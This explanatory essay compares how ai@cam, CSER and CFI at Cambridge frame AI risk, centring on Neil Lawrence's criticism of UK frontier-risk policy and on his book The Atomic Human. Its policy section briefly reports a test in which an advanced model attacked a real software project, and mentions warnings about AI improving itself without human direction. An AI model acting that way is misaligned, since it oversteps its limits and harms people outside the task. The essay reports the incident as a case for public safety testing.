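# How ai@cam frames AI risk, compared with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

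## The three Cambridge bodies and what each says it is for

Three bodies at the University of Cambridge work on what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to society. ai@cam, a University-wide programme begun in 2022, funds and connects AI projects that have a public use. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which dates from 2012, studies threats that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016, studies only AI, both what it does now and what it may do decades from now.

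A few terms recur in the argument over which dangers of AI deserve attention first. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic that left too few survivors to rebuild. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. When the UK government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, that meant models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which stronger models have since overtaken. The frontier-risk framing is the view that AI policy should put the severe dangers of such models first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, such as a single system that could replace both a solicitor and a structural engineer. Definitions vary, and Neil Lawrence, the computer scientist who has led ai@cam, rejects the notion. Present harms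 are those caused by AI already in use, as when fraud-detection software wrongly flags honest benefit claimants and their payments stop. The categories overlap, since a frontier model that produces convincing false news does present harm.

### ai@cam

ai@cam's founding document is *Building Cambridge's AI capabilities*, a review that Lawrence led with Jessica Montgomery. It was published in April 2022, after a survey and workshops among the University's AI researchers. Its phrase for whom AI should benefit, "science, citizens and society", is still ai@cam's motto in 2026. The review doesn't define these three terms separately, but its proposals show what they mean. For science, researchers in every discipline would use AI to speed up discovery, as biologists had begun to do with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. Citizens would have a say in research, and Lawrence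 and Montgomery give the example of a Cambridge ovarian cancer programme in which patients help to frame the research questions. The proposals concerning society are mostly about who benefits from AI.

Who gains from AI is also a concern throughout the review. Firms that already have well-kept data and skilled staff benefit, many others do not, and the gap between them widens. Part of the review's remedy is to raise absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to take in and use outside knowledge. A passage on Birmingham City Council illustrates the obstacles. In 2019 the council set a target of net zero carbon emissions by 2030, two decades ahead of the national target. For its work on housing, it wanted data that linked buildings, social conditions and the local environment. Officials often had to rely on reports from earlier initiatives, with data that others had collected for other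 purposes, a problem that a better algorithm would have done little to solve.

Lawrence and Montgomery were wary of hype, too. They cited a UK review of breast-screening systems in which 94% of the systems were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists, and a survey of hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 that found none fit for clinical use. Both findings predate the present generation of models, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do in medicine today, but they show that in 2022 the founders were worried about AI that people deploy carelessly or that works less well than its promoters promise. In ai@cam's launch post, *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* (2022), they likened the marketing of AI to Panacea, the Greek goddess of the universal remedy, and placed ai@cam closer to her sister Hygeia, with the job of keeping the research system healthy and fair.

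ai@cam supports AI innovation, and its idea of "public benefit" readily includes business. The review ties the programme to the government's National AI Strategy, whose aims include growth as well as trustworthy governance, and quotes an estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the UK economy by 2035. ai@cam's current mission, stated in *Our vision*, is to drive "a new wave of AI innovation", and its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists spin-out companies among the year's results, alongside clinical tools and work with councils.

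Lawrence signed ai@cam's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) as chair and Montgomery as director. Montgomery is still director in the 2026 report, which lists Lawrence as a member of the steering group but does not name the group's chair. Lawrence took a doctorate at Cambridge and, according to Wikipedia's *Neil Lawrence*, held posts at Sheffield and Manchester before joining Amazon in 2016 as a director of machine learning. OpenUK's *Prof Neil Lawrence* records that Lawrence returned to academia after three years at Amazon and became Cambridge's first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. Lawrence also criticised government policy in 2023 and wrote the book *The Atomic Human*, both in a personal capacity and not as statements of ai@cam's policy.

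### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER has three founders: Martin Rees, then the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* gives their purpose in 2012 as "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". The first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015. The centre's stated aims are to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", to develop methods for spotting and assessing extreme risks, and to work out preventive measures with industry and policymakers. CSER, like ai@cam, also wants the benefits of new technology, and says so on the same page.

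CSER's phrase lacks the word "permanent", and the centre is in practice also interested in disasters from which humanity might recover. In *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, a University of Cambridge feature from November 2023, CSER's then director, the historian Matthew Connelly, gave the example of a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. The soot could cool the planet and cause a global famine, which would be a catastrophe on a scale hard to imagine but would probably not drive humanity extinct.

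The example has nothing to do with AI, which is typical of CSER's work. CSER names four research areas: AI, biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Sonja Amadae, the political scientist who has directed the centre since March 2025, works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In 2026 CSER published an open textbook on nuclear weapons with the University of Helsinki.

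AI does enter that project, as a possible influence on leaders' decisions. Amadae points out in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* that leaders facing a nuclear decision may have only about 15 minutes, that they might default to AI systems, and that some of these systems tend to favour rapid escalation. This could happen without AGI, given a flawed system and an official in a hurry. It is close to the careless deployment that worried Lawrence and Montgomery in 2022, but with nuclear weapons involved. Existential risk therefore differs from lesser harm in its outcome, not in whether the AI involved is already in use or still imagined.

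### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CFI began as an offshoot of CSER, which lists CFI's 2016 launch among its achievements. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded it with a £10 million grant. CFI's partners are the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. According to the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, CFI's mission is to work on the opportunities and challenges of AI, "short-term as well as long-term". Its practical goal is for humans to make the best of AI over the coming decades.

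The founding statements in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* cover both AI's potential to transform humanity's future and the dangers of its limitations. Stephen Hawking wrote that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Price, who had helped to found CSER and became CFI's academic director, called machine intelligence "likely to be a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event". Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research, made the more practical point that AI has limitations, which present "grave dangers given uncritical use". Unlike Hawking's statement, Boden's would fit in ai@cam's review.

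CFI's work has remained broad. When the University ran its 2023 feature, Dorian Peters, then an associate director, worked on how software design affects wellbeing, while colleagues studied justice and discrimination or theories of mind. Rachel Adams, CFI's current executive director, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fair and inclusive uses of AI. In the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, she speaks of helping to ensure that AI's future is "shaped in the public interest", which is closer to ai@cam's vocabulary than to CSER's.

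The part of CFI closest to CSER is AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme the two centres run together. It deals with the global risks and governance of advanced AI, and its director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works on frontier AI and is a former executive director of CSER (Centre for Science and Policy, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*). "Existential-risk centre" is therefore a fair description of CSER, but not of most of CFI's work.

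### Money and outside ties

ai@cam lives mainly on central University money and spends about 70% of its budget directly on research and innovation. Central government added £180,000 for its work with local councils. ai@cam is also looking for much larger sums, through philanthropy for a proposed Cambridge AI Lab and through partnerships with major technology companies. The training in AI for scientists that it reports as part of its work comes through the Accelerate Programme, which Schmidt Sciences pays for, as the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery's *Donor Report* (2025) acknowledges. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt.

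The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant for CSER and says the institute's support made possible a five-year director's post, which Connelly took up in July 2023. The institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. According to CSER, CFI's Leverhulme funding was for ten years, so the original term would end in about 2026.

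People on both sides have ties to the companies whose products are at issue. Lawrence used to work for Amazon, and his chair is named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so a suspicious reader might expect him to be lenient towards Google. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which builds frontier models, and the same reader might suspect that he profits from the belief that such models are uniquely powerful. However, he helped to set up CSER nine years before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have done so to benefit that investment. The ties are worth knowing, but nobody can judge from them whether an argument about AI risk is sound.

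### Where they sit in the University

Since November 2023, CSER and CFI have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, in the School of Arts and Humanities. Its third member is the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which does technical work on AI. Each centre continues to work in its own field. In 2026 the institute's *People* page lists Amadae as director of CSER. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, is academic director of CFI and co-director of the institute, and Adams is CFI's executive director.

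ai@cam stands outside this structure. It works across all six of the University's Schools, and the 2022 review says that it should build on what departments already do without centralising it. The University described the new institute at its launch as "closely tied" to ai@cam. How close the tie is in practice is hard to tell from ai@cam's side. When ai@cam set up its Policy Lab, around the time of the Bletchley summit, the partners it named were the Bennett Institute, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, and the Centre for Science and Policy. Neither CSER nor CFI was among them, although AI policy was the subject.

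No known ai@cam document compares the programme with either centre, and the founding review, launch post, vision page and 2025–26 report do not name them. The review's map of AI research at Cambridge lists "safety, security and control" as one of more than two dozen themes, at the same level as microscopy and financial services. This is weak evidence of disagreement, since a survey of the whole university's AI work had no particular reason to single out two centres. A comparison therefore has to draw on separate statements that each body made for its own purposes. The open criticism of the frontier-risk framing comes from Lawrence personally.

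## Neil Lawrence's criticism of UK policy before the 2023 Bletchley summit

The British government's AI White Paper of March 2023 left AI mainly to existing regulators, each in its own field. Two months later, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and Chloe Smith, the science and technology secretary. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the official account reproduced in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. *UK government acknowledges 'existential' risk of AI*, in the newsletter Industry Slice, reported that this was the first time the government had acknowledged such a risk.

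### The letter of June 2023

In a letter to Smith on 6 June, Lawrence (2023) said that the turn in the public debate worried him, and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He argued that practical remedies for known problems already existed, and that the government should be talking about those. He granted that any new technology has dangers, and did not claim that the existential risk from AI was zero.

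He named four. The Online Safety Bill would make internet platforms deal with harmful content, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill would curb the market power of the largest technology firms. The third was data intermediaries, organisations that manage data on behalf of the people it came from. The fourth was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format for public bodies to publish which algorithms they use in decisions about people. Lawrence also supported the White Paper's plan to strengthen existing regulators while watching for "emergent issues".

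All four remedies deal with present harms. A minister could not have used them to find out whether a new model could help a criminal write a computer virus. Watching for emergent issues might have revealed this, but Lawrence did not say who would do the watching or where they would get the expertise. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quotes an unnamed government adviser who complained that central government had not widely adopted the transparency standard and that the White Paper had not promoted it. So one of Lawrence's preferred measures was doing little in practice, though partly because ministers had neglected it, which rather supports his complaint about their attention.

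Lawrence listed five posts under his signature, including his Cambridge chair and two government advisory roles. He did not list ai@cam, although he wrote of technology that works for "people, science, and society", which is almost its motto. The government announced the Bletchley summit the day after the letter, so the letter was not a criticism of the summit.

### The end of two advisory bodies

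Both advisory roles ended within about three months. The AI Council, an independent committee that included Lawrence, had advised ministers since 2019. On 7 July the UK government announced the council's end in a short notice, *AI Council* (2023), citing the approaching end of members' fixed terms. A wider group of expert advisers would replace it and complement the new Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

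The other body was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on how public bodies use data and algorithms. Lawrence was the board's interim chair. The government disbanded the eight-member board in September without a public announcement. Lawrence told The Record that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it, though he did not say what they were. The department replied that the appointments had been for a fixed term and that it now wanted to draw on a broader range of experts.

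There is no evidence that this was punishment for the letter. Three months before Lawrence wrote it, ministers had promised in the White Paper to review the AI Council's role. The data ethics centre had been losing support for years. A former senior official there said that by the time the centre was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government was no longer invested in its work.

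The change affected the independence of the advice. Members of the old board were appointed through the public appointments process and kept minutes. With a pool of experts, officials choose whom to consult on each project and can avoid anyone they expect to object. Lawrence kept speaking publicly despite the closures. He appeared before a Lords committee that same month and was still giving evidence to Parliament in April 2026, as the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows.

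### Two kinds of state capacity

On 12 September 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and what they would mean for Britain over the next three years. Lawrence appeared alongside Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce for eleven weeks. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Lawrence introduced himself as a Cambridge professor who was "speaking independently" of the University. ai@cam did publicise his appearance in *'A moment of steerage' for AI technologies* (2023), but highlighted his general remarks about steering a complex technology and left out what he had said about the taskforce.

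Hogarth wanted to build what he called state capacity. Private companies had built nearly all the leading models, and they also judged whether those models were safe. When OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, its own staff tested it and published the results. Hogarth thought they had made an earnest effort, but that a government could not keep relying on companies "marking their own homework". When he took the job, his department had one person with a background in machine learning. He now had ten experts, and was connecting them with the security services to find out whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks.

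Lawrence also wanted the government to be more capable. He told the peers that he was "very supportive of these approaches", and he had chaired a group that fed ideas to the taskforce. His reservations were about what happens to expertise after it arrives. He explained them using the idea of absorptive capacity, which ai@cam's founding review had applied to businesses and councils.

Lawrence described two ways for an organisation to take in a new technology. The first is to put technical people in the teams that do the work. He had seen this in Amazon's supply chain, where the machine-learning specialists belonged to teams that understood the problem and felt responsible for solving it. Without that, he said, people deployed things that did not work. The second is to set up a central group of specialists, which absorbs deep expertise much faster but struggles to pass it on to everybody else.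 A central group therefore has to choose its projects very carefully, and Lawrence suggested that taskforce staff work with teams such as those in government call centres.

Each arrangement suits a different job. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes rare skills and secret knowledge, and the country needs to do it in only one or two places, so a central team is clearly the best choice. Hundreds of hospitals need to know whether new triage software works on their own patients, and a team in Whitehall can't answer that for all of them. Hogarth was describing the first job and Lawrence mostly the second, so much of their apparent dispute about organisation was about which job should come first.

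Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked Hogarth the harshest questions about his priorities and pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist. Hogarth called this "a sequencing challenge". He said security experts were warning of serious increases in risk, so the taskforce would deal with those first and build up its other work in parallel. He also denied that national security was remote from everyday life, citing the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which did £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

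This is a good reason to start with security, but a weaker one to expect the rest to follow. Companies keep releasing stronger models, and each one needs testing, so the first task never ends. Lawrence did not dispute that security mattered. He asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the work, as the Pentagon was in the United States, and wanted Britain to cooperate with Canada and its other intelligence allies.

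### Money and corporate power

Lawrence was also irritated by how much attention the taskforce was getting. He compared its budget, £100 million over five years by his account, with the roughly £7 billion that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, spends each year. That makes the taskforce's £20 million a year about 0.3% of UKRI's budget. Two research hubs, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and one on responsible AI, had also received £30 million each in public money. The second hub was announced at about the same time as the summit, and Lawrence could not understand why the press had ignored the announcement. When Hogarth spoke of the lack of expertise in government, Lawrence said he felt "a little annoyed", since he had been advising it for seven years.

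The comparison with UKRI makes the taskforce look smaller than it was, because UKRI funds every science. The taskforce had more money than the two hubs combined, and they are closer to it in subject. Still, its budget was too small beside UKRI's to have left the rest of British research short of money. If it took anything from Lawrence's priorities, it took ministers' time and public interest. Hogarth also had a practical defence of the cost, which was that he was trying to hire people to whom companies were offering ten times as much.

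Later in the hearing, Lawrence used the phrase "autocracy by the back door" about big technology companies, not the taskforce. The committee had asked whether power over AI should lie with these companies or with open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Lawrence said that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, believed America's only option was to back large technology companies. Putting those companies in control would effectively be autocracy, Lawrence said, and a democracy should look for another way. To his credit, he said this about Schmidt even though Schmidt's philanthropy pays for the Cambridge programme that trains scientists in AI. Lawrence (2024) returned to the theme in *State of Open*, arguing that big technology companies now endanger the open society and that their work needs outside scrutiny.

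Hogarth also worried about corporate power. He had sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour, and he told the peers that closed models can make a rich company richer and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had learned from. But he saw a danger in open models that Lawrence touched on only briefly. Nobody can withdraw an open model once a company has released it, and people had already adapted open image generators to make child sexual abuse material. Openness reduces a company's market power, which frontier testing does little to reduce, but it also makes a dangerous model harder to contain.

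### Is the AGI framing misleading?

Shortly after the hearing, The Record asked Lawrence about Hogarth's concern with AGI. Hogarth had written in the FT's magazine that spring that the race to "God-like AI" needed to slow down. Lawrence called the concern "a misleading framing". Even for someone who accepts the idea of AGI, he said, the question is "What pragmatically do you need to do about it now". This argument does not depend on his deeper reasons for rejecting AGI, which he sets out in *The Atomic Human*.

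Lawrence's remark is a better criticism of Hogarth's article than of his taskforce. It works well against anyone who talks about AGI and then proposes nothing, but the work Hogarth had described to the Lords was to test existing models for their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks. That would have been worth doing even if AGI were impossible.

In this remark, Lawrence also assumes that a government can decide what to do now without predicting how AI will develop, but often it can't. A government that expects much stronger models within five years has to start hiring and training testers today, since Hogarth needed eleven weeks to find his first ten. One that expects slow progress can wait and spend the money on its regulators. Lawrence was right to ask for a pragmatic answer, but he could not reach one without some view of how capable AI would become.

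### The summit and Cambridge's responses

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to find the next steps for developing frontier AI safely. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defined frontier AI for the summit in a way that left out most of the systems the data ethics board had worked on, such as software that predicts welfare fraud. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan told delegates that some of the risks were already harming people and that the existence of others was contentious. She then quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

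Lawrence does not appear to have commented publicly on the summit in October or November. *Neil Lawrence's Talks* (Lawrence, 2026) lists several lectures from those months, but none of the abstracts mentions the summit. The most relevant is a lecture of 21 November on coping with rapid change. In its notes, *How Do We Cope with Rapid Change Like AI/ML?*, which he has since revised, he compares disruption to a coin pusher, an arcade game in which a falling coin pushes the others along and those already at the edge drop. He thought that professionals were preoccupied with what generative AI would do to their own jobs, while the people most likely to suffer had little voice in policy. He was complaining about hype and inequality rather than Bletchley, and his criticism of the government dates from the months before the summit.

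ai@cam, for its part, joined in. As the University of Cambridge (2023) reported, it helped to run an event in the AI Fringe, a programme of public discussions around the summit. Members of the public boarded two double-decker buses in the middle of Cambridge for 15-minute conversations with AI researchers about work, health, education, creativity and security. The organisers repeated the event at the British Library on the summit's first day. Montgomery, ai@cam's director, called it a way to take part in "an important international conversation", and did not criticise the summit.

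The response from the existential-risk side came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* placed him at CSER, which he used to run, while Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* introduced him as director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme CSER shares with CFI. He was reacting as an expert, not announcing CSER policy. He considered the declaration, which the attending countries had agreed on the first day, an important step because it showed international agreement that future frontier systems could do catastrophic harm.

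Lawrence also criticised the companies. Six of them had just published safety policies, and his programme's analysis had found that these lacked key details. Like Hogarth, he thought companies should not mark their own homework, but he wanted a wider group to oversee them, made up of academics, civil society and governments. He also warned that the methods for testing general-purpose models were still immature, so a government could not simply buy a reliable test.

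Ó hÉigeartaigh then turned to fairness, privacy and bias in AI systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable people. Attention to frontier risks, he said, "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms". That is consistent with Lawrence's view, but the two still disagree about whether warnings of catastrophe deserve a large place in policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the prominence that Bletchley gave them, while Lawrence had spent the summer trying to keep the government's attention on other issues.

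### What happened to the policy

The Lords committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, in February 2024. It found that the government had come to focus too narrowly on high-stakes safety. It called concerns about existential risk exaggerated, and asked ministers to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and to nearer-term risks. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, by an investor who had given evidence, summed up the report as a call to reject "the safety panic". That summary omits the committee's worry that large companies would shape the rules in their own favour, a danger Lawrence had raised at the hearing.

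Yet the same committee thought it could not rule out a lesser catastrophe, even within three years. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and thought it naive to rely on a few firms' voluntary promises. This went further than Hogarth, who had asked for the ability to test but not for a legal duty. The committee heard from many other witnesses, so its conclusions can't be attributed to Lawrence's evidence. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the Lords did not debate the report until that November, when Britain had a new government.

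Meanwhile the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth had expected a team that began with national security to broaden its scope, but its successor narrowed it. This counts against his sequencing argument, at least as a forecast for his own organisation. The institute has since moved to the centre of government, which brings its specialists closer to the ministers who may have to act on a dangerous finding. The move does not in itself help a council or hospital judge its own software. Lawrence had pointed out this weakness in central teams.

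Hogarth has been proved right about testing. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that an advanced model had attacked a real software project during one of its tests. An attack on one project is very far from human extinction, and it doesn't show that the existential warnings of 2023 were correct. But it is a severe danger of the most capable models, and public officials could investigate it because the state had built its own expertise. Frontier testing would today rank near the top of an answer to Lawrence's question about what to do now.

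Political leaders have also adopted the language Lawrence objected to. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His warning is not evidence that the danger is real. Whether or not it proves right, two of his proposals, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, would at least stop companies from being the only judges of their own work.

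However, Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, *Business Quarter* reported in December 2026. Britain therefore still has no general AI law, and when a bank, school or hospital misuses AI, the existing regulators that Lawrence asked Smith to strengthen are largely responsible for dealing with it.

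## The argument of The Atomic Human

Lawrence's book *The Atomic Human* came out in June 2024, nine months after he called talk of AGI a misleading framing. The title refers to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who thought that repeatedly cutting matter in half would eventually leave a piece that couldn't be cut, an atom. Lawrence applies this idea to people, treating each skill that machines take over as a slice cut from the human being. Machines took over heavy labour in the age of steam, and can now play chess, translate and hold a conversation. He asks whether anything is left that a machine can't take.

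He thinks what remains is our limitations and vulnerabilities, rather than another skill. People can say very little in the time they have, they can lose their reputations, and they die. In *Skin in the game*, an interview for the investment firm Hg's podcast, he added that this is his own answer and that everyone is entitled to theirs.

No improvement in AI can refute the argument of The Atomic Human, because it rests on human traits such as a short life, which a machine doesn't acquire by learning to prove theorems. For the same reason, the argument can't be used to predict what machines will be able to do, which most arguments about AI risk depend on.

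### How slowly people communicate

The limitation that Lawrence can put numbers on is communication. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defined the embodiment factor as the ratio of how fast an agent computes to how fast it can communicate:

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{compute power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

An agent with a high embodiment factor is locked in, because it can share only a tiny part of what it thinks. The extreme case is Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of French *Elle*, who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke in 1995. He dictated a memoir by blinking, at about two minutes a word. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2022) uses an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that an English word carries about 12 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a coin toss. By that estimate, Bauby communicated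 about 6 bits a minute, while someone who speaks 160 words a minute communicates about 2,000.

Lawrence expresses the embodiment factor as the time an agent would need to communicate one second's worth of its own computation. The slides that Lawrence showed to the Bedford Skeptics in July 2026 give these figures:

| | Machine | Person | Bauby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, bits a minute | 600 billion | 2,000 | 6 |
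| Calculations a second | about 100 billion | a billion billion | a billion billion |
| Time to communicate one second's computation | 20 minutes | 5 billion years | 15 trillion years |

Lawrence's best-known number, 300 million, is 600 billion divided by 2,000. It compares how fast machines and people communicate, so it is not an embodiment factor. He likens it to the difference between walking speed and the speed of light. Monocle's *AI is not our enemy* gives it as 30 million, a tenth of the figure his slides support.

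The other figures are rough. Bauby communicated about 333 times more slowly than other people, so if their time is 5 billion years, his should be about 1.7 trillion, not 15 trillion. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and Lawrence (2016), in *What Kind of AI have we Created?*, assumed a thousand times less than he did a year later. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) independently estimates speech at 13 bits a second, or 780 a minute, which would widen the gap between people and machines to a factor of about 770 million. None of this weakens the argument, which depends only on the gap being enormous.

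### From slow speech to accountability

In 2017 Lawrence compared the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle tyres. The engine has far more power than the tyres can put onto the road, so that power has to be used with great control. People exercise this control by guessing what others think. Lawrence retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man who knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa, and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows what has happened, though neither of them has spoken.

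Shared culture also helps strangers communicate. Two people who both know who Henry Ford was can use him to make a complicated point in one sentence. Lawrence sees culture as part of how human intelligence works because it lets people cooperate even though they communicate slowly.

Lawrence then turns to why people trust each other. A corrupt judge risks disgrace, and someone who gives years of a short life to a cause shows that it matters to them. A machine risks nothing of the kind, so he thinks it can't take responsibility for a decision, even when it decides better than a person would. This issue arose when his coding assistant listed "AI Assistants" as the author at the top of a plan. The assistant was writing most of the code, but Lawrence would have to answer for the mistakes.

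In Koetsier's interview *AGI*, from about 2024, Lawrence warned about AI with a story from the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi. As he told it, a judge with a difficult case could throw the accused into the river and leave the verdict to the river gods, so that the judge avoided making an error and nobody was responsible. "AI is the River God", Lawrence said. In a talk with the same title as ai@cam's launch post, he connected accountability with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 argument that targets and procedures were undermining professionals' sense of duty. Automated decisions make it even more tempting to replace a responsible person with a process.

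This is the most useful part of his argument for public policy, but it barely depends on the bandwidth figures. A machine that talked as slowly as a person would still have no reputation to lose. Accountability also doesn't always need a mortal decision-maker, since courts can fine a company, which has no natural lifespan. Lawrence could reply that such penalties only work if they reach the people behind the company, and he complains about fly-by-night firms whose owners disappear with their reputations intact.

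Reviewers wanted more detail. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Atomic Human*, called the book "muddled" and found its notion of human judgement nebulous. Clegg (2024) gave it four stars and accepted that AI should not make life-changing decisions unchecked, but found little on how to prevent this. Lewis (2024), in *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, objected that Lawrence forgets that people drive their own history. This objection is fair when applied to his definition of people by their limits, but less fair when applied to his argument about accountability, because only beings who choose what to do can be held accountable.

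### Human-analogue machines

Before ChatGPT, Lawrence thought computers had no access to human culture. In his 2022 notes, he wrote that they "cannot be human enough". His example was the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which means little to anyone who has no idea what it is to lose a child.

Language models at least partly changed Lawrence's mind. He told Koetsier that a model has had to develop some sense of our culture to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. He calls it a human-analogue machine, after analogue computers such as the MONIAC, which used flowing water to model the flow of money through an economy. He thinks a language model's internal states similarly correspond to states in human heads. He considers the result as significant as the invention of writing and the printing press combined, because it lets ordinary people use a computer in their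 own words.

He hasn't quite reconciled this with his earlier view. In *Achievement and the Atomic Human*, Lawrence (2025) still wrote that a computer cannot understand the depth of the baby-shoes story. In the same lecture notes, he worries that people who rely on language models might end up "sleepwalking into a world that is managed by the machine", much as people who rely on satellite navigation can get worse at finding their way. This is a fear of losing control of AI, although it doesn't involve a hostile superintelligence.

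### Artificial general vehicles

Lawrence thinks people now expect AI to be a more intelligent human, much as people in Henry Ford's day, the story goes, would have asked for a faster horse. He calls AGI "kind of nonsense" and asks his listeners to imagine an "artificial general vehicle". Someone who wants exercise on the way to work needs a bicycle, and someone who wants to spy on the Soviet Union needs a plane that can outrun missiles. No vehicle is best in general, because the qualities conflict, as when a car that carries more is heavier and slower.

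He argues that intelligence involves similar trade-offs. A planner does well when a task goes as expected and an improviser when it doesn't, but both have to choose their approach before they know how the task will go. He therefore thinks that humanity needs many kinds of intelligence and that no single scale can rank them.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also want to drop AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus. But their advice is about which goals researchers should choose, so someone could follow it and still think that AGI is possible.

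The vehicle comparison is a good argument against the idea of a ladder of intelligence, with ants at the bottom, professors near the top and superintelligence above them. It is a weaker argument against a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, because a system could do every job in that range without being the best at any of them. Some of the trade-offs that constrain vehicles also don't apply to software. A truck can't turn into a bicycle, but the same model can plan for one user and improvise for another, and its operator can run many copies with different instructions.

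Lawrence also has a historical objection. He says the term "general intelligence" comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who was trying to support Francis Galton's theory that intelligence is like height. Eugenicists wanted Britain to breed more intelligent people so that it could compete with Germany. Lawrence sees a similarity between this and the demand for a better AI than China's.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but an idea can have ugly origins and still be true. Lawrence's own research is an example. He developed the Gaussian process latent variable model, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many measurements. Cho, in *&lt;The Atomic Human&gt; by Neil Lawrence*, recalls hearing him explain it at a Finnish university in 2013. The method is related to factor analysis, which Spearman invented to argue for general intelligence, but nobody would reject Lawrence's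 method on those grounds.

The history does show what can happen when powerful people believe in a single ranking of intelligence. *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), a paper on CFI's website, also describes how eugenicists used measures of intelligence to oppress minorities. Yet it calls AGI "still a major challenge", which implies that the concept is not nonsense.

### Who controls the machines

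Lawrence does think that AI is dangerous. He told Koetsier that the idea of existential risk conflates great inequalities of power with decisions that machines make without human intervention. He considers the inequality harmful already, and expects the fragility that comes with it to overwhelm society before any technical catastrophe could. His example of this fragility is CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update in 2024 brought down computers around the world. He would like many more suppliers, so that a teacher in Quebec with an idea for French-speaking pupils does not have to wait for Google to take an interest. BBC Radio 4 titled its interview with him *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy'*.

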